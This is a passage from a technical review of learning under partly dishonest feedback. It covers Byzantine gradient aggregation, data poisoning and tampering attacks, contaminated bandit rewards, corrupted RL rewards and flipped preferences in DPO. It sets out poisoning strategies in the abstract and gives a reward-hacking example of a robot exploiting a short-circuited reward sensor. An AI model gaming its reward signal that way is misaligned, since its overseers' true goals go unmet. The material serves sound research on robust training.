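| 4 | 92.0 | 443.8 | 125.4 | 118.5 |
| 5 | 95.7 | 454.1 | 174.3 | 128.7 |

In the 2024 results, two free-riders among seven participants were enough to ruin the generator, even though 71 per cent of the feedback was honest. Unlike a mostly honest adversary, a free-rider with fixed random weights makes the same errors in every round, so the errors do not average out. Its feedback also depends on the image and not just on an honest score, so it does not meet Xu and colleagues' definition.

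Much of the gap may come from how the free-riders drew their random weights, which changed between the two versions. In 2022, they all drew them the same way honest participants did. In 2024, each chose one of four methods, some of which may have produced larger weights. The GANs were WGAN-GPs, whose penalty keeps the slopes of honest critics near one, but nothing limits the slope of an untrained critic, so a free-rider with large weights could dominate the average.

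Free-riders did less harm when they used a discriminator already trained on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs. A third type trained on the generator's output as if it were real. The distance was 299.8 with two such free-riders and 449.8 with five, nearly as bad as with random weights.

In the defence by Zhao and colleagues, the server sends all participants the same 500 generated images every ten rounds and compares their scores with those of two discriminators of its own, one untrained and one trained on real data. It then excludes participants whose scores look abnormal. With ten free-riders and five honest participants, this reduced the distance from 470.8 to 140.2. The server needs its own real images for this, 5,000 in these experiments. Swapping discriminators weakens the test, because a free-rider can acquire a properly trained one from an honest participant. With ten free-riders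 and swapping, the defence reduced the distance only from 477.5 to 427.7.

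## 2017 to 2026: poisoned data and distributed training

Free-riders could ruin a GAN, probably because the server averaged everyone's feedback. Averaging causes the same problem in distributed training generally. Many computers, called workers, each compute a gradient from their own data, and a server combines the gradients into one model update. Most research on dishonest workers assumes a Byzantine adversary, which controls a fixed minority of the workers and can make them send anything in every round.

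Other adversaries are closer to the mostly honest one because chance or a budget limits how often they can interfere. The table compares them on the four questions that define a corruption model. A report can be a score, a gradient or a training example.

| Adversary | Who decides which reports change | What the adversary sees | What it may send | What the learner knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | Chance, for each report | The score | A distortion of the score from a finite list | Neither the rate nor which reports are false |
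| Byzantine workers | The adversary, which controls the same minority in every round | Everything | Anything | A limit on the number of corrupt workers |
| p-tampering | Chance, for each example | Earlier examples and the current one | Any possible example with its correct label | That every label is correct |
| p-budget tampering | The adversary, up to a share p of the examples | Earlier examples and the current one | Any possible example with its correct label | That every label is correct |
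| (k, p)-poisoning | The adversary picks k parties and may distort each one's data by up to p | Earlier examples | Data close to what the party would honestly send | Anything, since the attack works on every learner |
| Randomly corrupted gradients | Chance, at each step | Everything | Anything | A limit on the rate |
| Intermittently Byzantine workers | Chance, in spells, for each worker | Everything | Anything | Limits on how often workers change |
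| At most q corrupted steps | The adversary | Past gradients and the current one | Anything | The limit q |
| Unequal corruption rates | Chance, at a different rate for each sample | All samples | Anything | Each sample's rate |

### Averages, medians and trimmed means

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a server cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker if it combines the workers' vectors linearly, for example by averaging them. Suppose nine honest workers report a gradient of 1 and the tenth reports −109. The average is −10, so the server takes a step ten times too long in the wrong direction. The tenth worker can produce any average by changing the number it sends. Giving it a smaller weight doesn't help, because it can send a larger number. The paper appeared at a conference later that year as *Machine Learning with Adversaries*,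 and recent work such as *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) cites it under that title.

Their own rule, Krum, uses the one worker's vector that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Simpler rules treat each coordinate of the gradient separately. The median takes the middle value, which is 1 in the example. The trimmed mean, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) defines it, drops the b largest and the b smallest values and averages the rest. If at most b workers are Byzantine, any Byzantine value that is kept has b dropped values above it and b below it. At most b − 1 other workers are Byzantine, so each of these groups contains at least one honest value. The adversary can therefore move the result only within the range of the honest values.

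Early proofs dealt with one rule at a time, but according to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), general conditions have since taken their place. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, state the usual condition, (f, κ)-robustness. Take any n − f of the n workers as the honest ones. The squared distance between the rule's output and their average must be at most

κ × (their average squared distance from their own average).

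The condition requires f to be below n/2. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all satisfy it for some κ, and *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) notes that a κ of order f/n gives the best achievable training error.

If all the honest workers send the same vector, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector, even if 49 per cent of the workers are lying. The engineer with six truthful assistants and four liars is in this position, and so is right from the first round. But in practice honest workers send different vectors, and the adversary can exploit the differences.

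Suppose that eight of ten workers report 0, two report 5, and the server is given the fact that exactly two workers are Byzantine. If the Byzantine workers are the two that report 5, the honest average is 0. If they are among those that report 0, the honest average is 10/8, or 1.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it can't distinguish honest workers with unusual data from Byzantine ones, and its estimate will be off by at least 0.625 in one of the cases.

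If the workers differ only because each has a small random sample, larger samples reduce the problem. If their data come from different sources, it is permanent. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the resulting error floor. Let G² measure how much the honest workers' gradients differ, and suppose that f of n workers are Byzantine and the server guards against f̂ of them, where f̂ is at least f. For some problems, the squared gradient at the end of training cannot fall below

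f̂G²/(n − f − f̂),

and good rules come within a constant factor of this value. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the floor is 0.125G² if the server guards against 10 and 0.5G² if it guards against 30. Caution is therefore expensive, but a server that guards against too few loses its guarantee altogether.

Simulations also show that the harm is limited but not eliminated. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) tested the trimmed mean and the median with 10 and 20 per cent of the workers Byzantine. Training improved quickly and then levelled off, as it did without attackers, but it fluctuated more and ended further from the right answer.

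*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* finds that Byzantine workers, which can send any vector, do more harm to the model's performance on new data than workers that can only corrupt their own data and then compute an honest gradient from it.

GISKARD, built by Touat and colleagues, restricts what a worker can send. It finds the median by asking all workers whether their value is at most some number, counting the answers and halving the range each time. Locating a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes eleven questions. The protocol replaces any answer other than 0 or 1 with 0, so each liar can change a count by at most one. Cryptography hides the individual answers, and random noise added to the counts gives further privacy. The cryptographic steps reduce the tolerable share of liars from just under a half to just under a quarter. Still, the protocol worked in tests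 with up to a million workers.

### Tampering without false labels

A poisoning adversary attacks the training data instead of the gradients. Under p-tampering, the adversary has an independent probability p of being allowed to replace each training example, but only with a correctly labelled example that the true source could have produced. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) point out in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* that the adversary can therefore always deny tampering.

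The adversary can still use its choices to cause one particular mistake. Suppose a smuggler wants a customs official to wave him through, and an official trained honestly would have a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Whenever the smuggler can replace a traveller in the official's training, he draws genuine travellers at random. For each one, he estimates how likely the official would be to let the smuggler through if the rest of the training were honest. He is more likely to keep travellers who raise this estimate.

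For a learner whose rule depends only on its data, Mahloujifar and colleagues' bound simplifies. The attack can raise the probability of the mistake from μ to at least

μ/(1 − p(1 − μ)),

apart from an error as small as the adversary likes. At p = 0.4, 1 per cent becomes about 1.7 per cent. Even a smuggler who can only swap a traveller for one fresh random draw can raise it to 1.4 per cent. These figures hold for every learner and every problem, so an attack on a particular learner may do much better.

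This tampering cannot stop the official from learning the general rule. The examples the adversary leaves alone are still a random sample from the true source, and the rest are also correct. An official who picks any rule that fits every example therefore does at least as well as one who saw only the untouched examples. If 55 travellers are enough without tampering, the official needs about 550 at p = 0.9, and somewhat more in case the adversary leaves fewer than 55 of them alone. Learning is possible at any p below 1, whereas malicious noise at any positive rate leaves some error that more examples cannot remove.

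Correct labels can never cancel each other out, so one half is not a threshold here. The attacker's gain is also limited. The attack multiplies the probability of his chosen mistake by at least some factor, but more training data may reduce the initial probability.

The result changes if the adversary can look at the examples before choosing which ones to replace. Suppose one traveller in twenty carries a violin case, and the adversary may replace one example in ten. It can replace every violinist with an ordinary traveller, correctly labelled. The official never sees a violinist in training, so has to guess about them, and a wrong guess means an error of 5 per cent. More data don't help, because the adversary can still replace one example in ten. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that for every share p, some learnable problem becomes unlearnable in this way.

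Learning is still possible if the adversary has the same budget but must choose the examples before seeing them. The harm therefore comes from the ability to select examples after seeing them, as it did when an adversary used all its flips on one region of a GAN's data.

### Parties that are all slightly dishonest

Byzantine training divides the workers into honest and corrupt ones. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, allow corrupted parties to be partly honest. In (k, p)-poisoning, m parties supply training examples and the adversary corrupts k of them. Each example from a corrupted party must come from a distribution within total variation distance p of the honest one. For example, a corrupted party may submit an honest example with probability 1 − p and the adversary's choice otherwise. If p is 1, the adversary controls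 k parties completely. If k equals m and p is small, the adversary corrupts every party, but each party's distribution stays close to the honest one.

The adversary influences each example with probability q = pk/m on average. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that it can raise the probability of any bad outcome that depends on the data from μ to at least

μ^(1 − pk/m).

With all the parties corrupted, p = 0.4 and μ = 1 per cent, the bound is 0.01^0.6, or about 6.3 per cent. The attack needs no false labels if the honest data have none. An efficient version achieves nearly the same bound.

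In this attack, whenever the adversary can choose an example, it repeatedly simulates the rest of the training with honest examples until one simulation ends in the bad outcome. It then submits the first example from that simulation.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the exponent comes from. Let h be the probability, given the examples so far, that honest training from now on would end badly. It starts at 0.01 and reaches 1 in any run that ends badly, a 100-fold increase. When the adversary chooses an example, the simulation makes each candidate more likely by the factor by which that candidate multiplies h. An adversary that chose every example would make each bad run 100 times as likely, making the bad outcome certain. An adversary that chooses each example with probability q gains, on average, a share q of this growth on a logarithmic scale, so bad runs as a whole become at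 least 100^q times as likely, which is 6.3 times at q = 0.4.

The proof does not require the adversary's opportunities to be independent, so it also covers p-tampering and strengthens the earlier bound from 1.7 to 6.3 per cent. The bound cannot be improved in general. If the bad outcome requires a very large number of examples to turn out as the adversary wants, each independently and with a high probability, then an adversary who controls a random share q of them reaches exactly this bound in the limit.

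This bound does not depend on how the dishonesty is spread. With ten parties, q is 0.1 whether one party is fully corrupt or all ten each hand over a tenth of their data to the adversary. In both cases 1 per cent becomes at least 1.6 per cent, whatever rule combines the data. A server might be able to identify and exclude the single corrupt party, but excluding parties cannot help when all ten are equally dishonest.

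The size of the threat depends on how reliable training was to begin with. At q = 0.4, a failure probability of one in a billion rises to about four in a million, which may still be acceptable. The theorem matters mainly for failures that are already fairly likely.

### Gradients corrupted at random moments

*On Robustness of the Normalized Subgradient Method with Randomly Corrupted Subgradients* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) came closest to applying the mostly honest model to gradients. At each step, a single learner receives the true gradient with probability 1 − p, and otherwise any vector an all-knowing adversary chooses. Ordinary gradient descent fails at any positive p, because the adversary can make up for reporting rarely by sending longer vectors.

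Their remedy is to use only the gradient's direction and to take steps of a fixed schedule of lengths, proportional to 1/t at step t. The method reaches the minimum if

p < cos φ/(1 + cos φ),

where φ is the largest angle between the true gradient and the direction that leads straight away from the minimum. An honest step of length s brings the learner closer by roughly s cos φ or more. A corrupted step takes it at most s further away. The learner makes progress on average if (1 − p) cos φ exceeds p, which is the same condition.

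If the gradient always points straight away from the minimum, φ is zero and the threshold is one half. If φ is 60 degrees, the threshold is one third. For smooth, strongly convex (bowl-shaped) functions, Turan and colleagues give a threshold of 1/(1 + c), where c is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. In a long, narrow bowl with c = 99, the method is guaranteed to work only if fewer than one gradient in a hundred is false.

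An honesty probability above one half is not enough here, because an honest gradient may point only roughly in the right direction, while the adversary can always send one that points in exactly the wrong direction. It was enough for symmetric objectives with an ideal discriminator.

When the condition holds, there is no error floor. The expected squared distance from the minimum after T steps is at most of order (log T)/T. The proof assumes that the true gradients have no sampling noise, and the learner needs an upper bound on p to set its step sizes.

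The same four researchers extended the idea to many workers a year later. In the model of Turan, Uribe and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Distributed Optimization With Randomly Corrupted Gradients*, every worker can become Byzantine and later recover. An honest worker turns Byzantine in the next round with probability p_b, and a Byzantine one turns honest with probability p_t, where

0 < p_b < p_t < 1/2.

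In the long run, each worker is honest for a share p_t/(p_t + p_b) of the time, which is more than half. The examples include a hacker who sometimes gets past a firewall and stays in until someone notices, and a bilingual person whose phone helps train an English text predictor while they type in another language after work.

Suppose p_b is 0.05 and p_t is 0.2. Each worker is then honest 80 per cent of the time. Its honest spells last 20 rounds on average, and its Byzantine spells last five. If ten workers change state independently, six or more of them are Byzantine at once in about six rounds in a thousand. In those rounds, a median across workers can return whatever the adversary wants, and a single enormous step could undo all earlier progress. Methods that assume an honest majority in every round do not cover this case.

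Turan and colleagues' algorithm, RANGE, has three layers of defence:

- For each worker, the server combines the gradients from the last m rounds into one. In each coordinate it finds the median and averages the values nearest to it.
- The server combines the results for all the workers in the same way.
- It scales the combined gradient to a fixed length before taking a step.

The first layer relies on each worker's honesty over time, and the second relies on the group's honesty at one moment. The third limits the damage if both fail. A longer window is more likely to contain mostly honest reports, but its older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model. The best window length depends on how quickly the workers change state.

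For strongly convex functions, RANGE approaches the minimum at a geometric rate but is only guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of it. For other smooth functions, it approaches a neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, at a rate of 1/√T. These guarantees are weaker than the exact convergence in the 2020 paper, but the setting is harder because false reports arrive in long runs and honest gradients contain sampling noise.

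### Budgets and unequal rates

Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, model an adversary that sees each gradient as it arrives and can choose up to q of the T gradients to replace with anything. The learner is given q. It clips each gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a certain length, and steadily reduces its step size to nearly zero.

For smooth convex functions and noise of finite variance, the final error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

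LR²(ℓ + q)/T + σR√((ℓ + q)/T), where ℓ = log(8/δ).

Here R bounds the starting distance from the minimum, L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and σ is the size of the noise. For 99 per cent confidence, ℓ is about 6.7, and each corrupted gradient increases it by one.

If q stays at 100 while the number of steps grows from ten thousand to a million, the square root falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. If q is always 1 per cent of the steps, it stays at about 0.1 however long training lasts. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this. For every algorithm there is a problem on which, with probability at least one quarter, its error is at least of order σR√(q/T), up to a ceiling of order LR².

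Their proof relies on rare but informative gradients. Suppose that one gradient in 200 shows which way the minimum lies, the rest are zero, and the adversary may replace one in 100. It can replace nearly all the informative gradients with zeros, just as the adversary with a budget removed all the violinists from the official's training. If chance decided which gradients the adversary could replace, it would miss 99 in 100 of the informative ones.

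Chance itself need not treat all reports equally. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, consider samples with different, known probabilities of corruption, such as medical records from several hospitals. For estimating the mean of values that lie within a distance r of zero, they prove that the best possible squared error is, up to a constant factor,

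r² × the smallest value of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of samples whose corruption rate is at most t. The first term falls as the estimator uses more samples, while the second rises as it admits less reliable ones.

Suppose 100 samples have a corruption rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 have a rate of 20 per cent. Using only the 100 gives 0.01 + 0.0001, or about 0.010. Using all of them gives about 0.040, so it is better to throw away 99 per cent of the data. If the larger group had a rate of 5 per cent, using everything would give about 0.0026, and the larger group would be worth keeping.

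The term t² is an error floor for any single rate. Even if 95 per cent of the samples are honest, an adversary that can send anything can shift the estimate by an amount that more data will not remove. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that estimation is impossible in general if every rate is at least one half. The learner needs only estimates of the rates that are correct to within a constant factor, and it may be able to get these from each source's past performance.

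### An honest majority at every stage

Medians and trimmed means work when several workers compute versions of the same vector. But very large models may not fit on one worker, so some systems split a model's layers into consecutive stages, which pass intermediate results, called activations, forward and gradients back. An error in an early stage then spreads through all the later ones, and honest workers in those stages may appear to be at fault.

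*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of what the workers in a stage have sent and compares every new vector with it. The method bans a worker after five suspicious vectors, although a long enough run of normal ones erases earlier violations. It assumes that honest workers run the first and last stages and that all workers are honest during a warm-up period. It also requires fewer than half the workers in each stage to be malicious.

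An adversary that could place its workers freely would need only 50 of them to deny an honest majority to a stage of 100. If the system assigns workers to stages at random, the adversary needs far more. With s stages of d workers, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious workers is at most

s × [d/2 − √((d/2) ln(s/ε))].

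For 8 stages of 100 workers and ε = 1 per cent, the bracket is 50 − 18.3, or about 31.7, so the lemma allows 253 malicious workers out of 800. This limit is conservative, because a stage would then receive about 32 malicious workers on average, with a standard deviation of a little over 4, and 50 would be extremely unlikely.

Unlike in the mostly honest model, chance only determines where the malicious workers are placed. This happens once, and they may then lie in every round. The protection also depends on large stages. Most of the experiments used 16 stages of 8 workers, for which the lemma allows no malicious workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead fixed the number of malicious workers in each stage, usually at two or three out of eight.

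The main tests of SENTINEL used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those were active at a time. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. When malicious workers sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss was 11.76 without SENTINEL and 3.81 with it.

One of the attacks resembles a flipping adversary. The malicious workers reversed the sign of each number in a vector with probability 1, 10 or 30 per cent. When they flipped activations, SENTINEL caught all of them and kept the loss below 3.85, compared with 4.57 to 4.67 without it. When they flipped gradients, SENTINEL caught none of them, and the loss ended between 3.94 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues cite such cases in support of a theorem that attacks too small to detect can do only limited harm. But only about 6 per cent of the workers were attacking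 at any time, so even at the highest flip rate fewer than 2 per cent of the signs were wrong.

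## 2017 to 2026: false rewards and false preferences

In distributed training, the server receives a report from every worker in every round, but a learner that acts on rewards receives feedback only on the action it has just taken. A few false reports can therefore steer it away from an option before it has collected any true ones. Several groups have studied such learners, assuming that each report is true with probability above one half. They share all or part of this assumption with Xu and colleagues, but do not use the name "mostly honest adversary".

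### The median and its error floor

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards it does not know in advance. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, give the example of a young researcher who wants to join the best-paid of several university departments and surveys their staff. Some respondents hide their salaries, some convert currencies wrongly, and some give a yearly figure instead of a monthly one. In their model, each response is honest with probability 1 − ε and can otherwise be any number.

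Averaging the responses works badly. If salaries range from zero to a million and one response in ten is false, the false ones can move the average by nearly 100,000. The median moves much less. Let F(x) be the share of honest responses at or below x, and G(x) the same share for the false ones. At the median of all the responses,

(1 − ε)F + εG = ½.

G can be anything from 0 to 1, so F must lie between

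(½ − ε)/(1 − ε) and ½/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.1, these limits are 0.44 and 0.56, so the adversary can move the reported median only between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest salaries. At ε = 0.4, the range runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, and at ε = 0.5 it covers everything.

Collecting more responses doesn't narrow this range. If honest salaries follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the error floor is 0.14σ at ε = 0.1 and 0.97σ at ε = 0.4. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, even one designed for bell curves. Two such curves with centres 0.28σ apart overlap so much that an adversary who controls a tenth of the responses can make them produce identical data. Any single estimate must then be at least 0.14σ from one of the two centres.

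Altschuler and colleagues compare three adversaries. An oblivious adversary fixes its false distributions in advance. A prescient one knows every honest response, past and future, and which responses it will be able to falsify. It does no more damage to the median than the oblivious one, because the best attack is to send extremely high or low numbers, which doesn't require that knowledge. The third, which they call malicious, can also make falsification more likely for some honest values than for others, like a hacker who tries harder to alter particular records. This adversary can raise the median by removing low salaries as well as adding high ones, so it can move the median anywhere between the ½ − ε and ½ + ε quantiles. At ε = 0.1, that is the 40th to the 60th percentile, and the floor for a bell curve rises from 0.14σ to 0.25σ.

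The bandit model's terms for adversaries differ from the older ones. Kearns and Li's malicious noise is closer to the prescient adversary, because the adversary in their model cannot choose which honest examples to remove. The bandit model's malicious adversary is closer to nasty noise.

### When an error floor does not matter

The researcher needs to know only which department pays best, not the exact salaries. An error floor makes that impossible to determine only if it is large compared with the difference between departments. Altschuler and colleagues therefore subtract both departments' floors from the difference between their true medians and call the result the effective gap. If it is positive, enough responses will identify the better department. If it is zero or negative, the adversary can give both departments the same reported median, and no amount of data will show which one pays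 more.

Suppose two departments' median salaries differ by σ. At ε = 0.1, the effective gap is 0.72σ. The number of responses required grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the survey has to be about 1.9 times as large as with honest respondents, or about four times as large against an adversary that picks which salaries to falsify. At ε = 0.3, no survey is large enough.

A simple procedure needs close to the smallest possible number of responses. It surveys all the departments, drops any whose median is clearly too low, and continues with the rest. Some faster procedures designed for honest data fail under contamination. They may discard the best department if another is almost as good, then discard that one for a third, relying on the small losses to add up to a small total. But contamination adds unavoidable uncertainty to each comparison, so the total can be large.

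An adversary whose false responses have the same distribution in every department can make the reported medians tie, but can't reverse their true order. In a GAN, too, an adversary is easier to withstand if it treats real and generated copies of a sample alike.

In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) look for the arm with the highest mean instead of the highest median. They assume that extreme honest rewards are very rare, which lets them estimate the mean despite the contamination, but they can't reduce the error below a similar floor.

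### Collecting enough true rewards

A learner often has to earn rewards while it learns, unlike a survey, which can collect all its responses before a decision is made. The learner's performance measure is then regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that can alter the observed reward in each round with a fixed probability ρ. The adversary may add a number of any size and adapt its choice to what has happened so far.

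A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. Estimating the reward with the median instead of the average is not enough to protect the algorithm from false rewards. With probability ρ, the adversary can turn the first reward from the best arm into an enormous loss. If it does, the algorithm never tries that arm again, because the median of a single reward is that reward. At ρ = 0.1, this happens in at least one run in ten, and in those runs the regret grows in proportion to time.

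Guan and colleagues solve the problem by forcing the algorithm to return to every arm at a slowly falling rate, so that after T rounds it has tried each one at least about log T times. True rewards then outnumber false ones for every arm, so the median is reliable again. The forced trials add little regret. Total regret is of order log T, the best possible order even without an adversary, so it only about doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

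This guarantee requires more than honesty above one half. For arms whose rewards follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, the stated condition is

ρ < Φ(Δ/4σ) − ½,

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table compares this condition with the limits that follow from Altschuler and colleagues' two ranges for the median.

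| Gap between the two best arms | Limit if chance picks the false rewards | Limit if the adversary favours certain values | Condition in Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| σ | 28% | 19% | 10% |
| 2σ | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| 4σ | 49% | 48% | 34% |

The limits approach one half only when the arms are easy to tell apart. If the arms are similar, even an adversary that is honest four times out of five can hide which one is better.

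In simulations with ten arms and a gap of 2σ, attacks hit either 12.5 or 30 per cent of the rounds. They lowered the rewards of the best arm and raised those of the others by up to 1,800 times σ. Over 100,000 rounds, only the median algorithms with enough forced trials kept their regret logarithmic. The 30 per cent rate is above the 19 per cent in the table. The paper's more general theorem allows any rate below 34 per cent but requires far more forced trials than the simulations used, so the algorithms did better than the theory guarantees.

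Guan and colleagues also tested the algorithms on real radios that had to choose among five channels while a jammer attacked at random. The channels' average signal quality ranged from 28 to 41 decibels, and a successful attack reduced it to between 5 and 10. Both median algorithms settled on the best channel within 2,000 rounds.

These results depend on chance limiting when the adversary can act. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which an adversary able to alter every reward defeated standard algorithms with changes totalling only about log T. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Lui and Hajiesmaili, 2024) analyses an adversary that sees which arm the learner has chosen before changing the reward, and whose changes can total at most C. With K arms and a known C, the paper's algorithm has regret of order (K/Δ) log T + KC. This bound is useful if C stays small. If the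 adversary can change one reward in ten by a full unit, C grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, as regret would for a learner that never improved.

### Correcting rewards with a known error rate

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the learner's next situation, or state. The learner tries to maximise its total reward over many steps, so even small errors can accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes false rewards with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each reported reward for each true one. If the learner knows the table, it can replace each reported reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward.

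Suppose the true reward is 1 or 0 and the adversary flips it with probability p. The surrogate is

(1 − p)/(1 − 2p) for a reported 1, and −p/(1 − 2p) for a reported 0.

At p = 0.2, the surrogate rewards are 1.33 and −0.33. A true reward of 1 produces 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a true reward of 0 produces 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. At p = 0.4, the surrogates are 3 and −2. They still have the right average but vary much more. The upper bound on the number of samples grows by 1/(1 − 2p)², the same factor as for random classification noise.

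With two reward levels, flips turn an average reward of r into p + (1 − 2p)r. This preserves the order of any two rewards, but the constant p still needs correcting if the learner can influence how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot earns 0 for each move and 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the task. With flips at p = 0.2, each move earns 0.2 on average and the goal earns 0.8. The robot earns 2.8 on average if it wanders for ten moves first and 0.8 if it goes straight to the goal, so it learns to wander.

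With three or more reward levels, false rewards can even change the order of the actions' average rewards. Suppose one action always earns 6 and another always earns 5, but the adversary reports the 5 as 10 four times in ten. The second action then appears to earn 7 on average, although the adversary reports every reward truthfully at least 60% of the time. A learner that knows these probabilities can count each reported 5 as 1.67 and leave the other rewards unchanged. The second action's average is then 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, which is its true reward.

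Such a correction exists whenever the confusion matrix is invertible. If the adversary reports every reward level truthfully more than half the time, each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined, which guarantees that the matrix is invertible. When rewards come from a finite list, a learner that knows the matrix can therefore correct, on average, for any false reports by a mostly honest adversary. It cannot do so without knowing the matrix, because the learner in the last example would receive the same rewards if the second action really did earn 10 four times in ten.

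Wang and colleagues also estimate the table. For each combination of state and action, the learner takes the most frequent reported reward as the true one and counts how often the others appear. This works only if the true reward for each combination is always the same and the learner returns to the same state many times. States rarely repeat in video games with image input, so Wang and colleagues treat neighbouring frames as one state.

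Wang and colleagues trained an algorithm on five Atari games with a noise level of 10 or 30 per cent. Correcting the rewards with an estimated table raised the total score by about 80 per cent at both noise levels, compared with using the false rewards directly. At the higher noise level, about 70 per cent of the improvement came from one game, Carnival, and the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. In some simpler tasks, corrected rewards led to faster learning than the true ones. They suspect that the extra randomness made the learner explore more.

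For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the scale into intervals and treat each as one level. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the model so that the reported rewards can be continuous too, and covers perturbations that change which behaviour appears best.

### Rewards that are false in particular places

The correction fails if the false rewards always occur in the same states. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot will observe the same false reward every time it returns to the shower. It has the same problem as the engineer whose assistant gives wrong calls only for the best aerial positions.

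Suppose a house has 100 places where a robot can be. In 99 of them, the robot observes the true reward, which is at most 0.9. In the shower, it observes a reward of 1, but the true reward is 0. The observed reward is correct in 99 per cent of places, but a robot that maximises it will spend all its time in the shower, where it is always false. Optimisation makes the problem worse because the learner seeks out high rewards, and a false reward can be higher than any true one. A GAN's generator can collapse into a small region of false feedback for the same reason.

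Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can solve the problem without some assumption about where the rewards may be false. Any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted to keep the observed rewards the same. The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it can do better in one only by doing equally worse in the other. Every learner's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the highest possible. For example, the robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but the reward for cakes might be the false one.

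Wang and colleagues note that their results don't contradict this theorem, because they assume that false rewards occur at random, with probabilities set by a fixed table. In the mirror world, an honest state becomes one that always gives the opposite of the true reward. Requiring every state to be honest more than half the time would rule this out.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that some states are known to be safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Learners that try to work out which rewards are false can still do very badly. Two remedies help. One is to give the learner information about a state from outside that state, so that a short circuit in the shower cannot affect everything the robot learns about showers. The other is to optimise less aggressively. If 20 of the 100 places report a reward of at least 0.8 and the robot chooses one of them at random, it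 will end up in the shower 5 per cent of the time, and its average true reward will be at least 0.76.

### Learners that change their own environment

A recommendation system can change its users' tastes, and its next training data then reflect those changed tastes. In performative reinforcement learning, the rewards and the consequences of actions both depend on the learner's current behaviour. Developers typically deploy such a system, collect data, retrain it and deploy it again, hoping to reach a stable point where retraining no longer changes it.

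*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) adds an adversary to this process. The adversary can corrupt a share ε < 1/2 of the data by replacing a reward with any number or reporting the wrong next state. For each coordinate of the gradient with respect to the learner's behaviour, the method finds the median and averages the share 1 − ε of the values closest to it.

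With enough data and retraining, and if the environment doesn't react too strongly to the learner, the result is close to a stable point. The distance from that point has a component proportional to √ε that more data cannot remove. Halving this component would require cutting the corruption by three quarters, for example from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Pollatos and colleagues leave open whether the square root is necessary.

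They tested the method on a grid of 64 squares. With 1 per cent of the data corrupted, ordinary averaging made the learner's behaviour swing between rounds, and the swings widened as the false rewards got larger. With the robust estimate, the size of the false rewards made almost no difference, but a higher rate of corruption still increased the error. The plots show how much the behaviour changed from one round to the next, so they are evidence that retraining settled down, but they don't show whether the resulting behaviour was good.

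### Flipped preferences

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to give each one a score. Direct preference optimisation, a common method for training language models on such comparisons, gives each answer an implicit score and uses the loss

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the score of the answer that the person preferred minus the score of the other one. If the person clicks on the wrong answer, m changes sign.

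Suppose each comparison is flipped with probability p. The correction for rewards also works for this loss, and Wang and colleagues in fact adapted it from earlier work on classification with wrong labels. The corrected loss is

[(1 − p) ℓ(m) − p ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2p).

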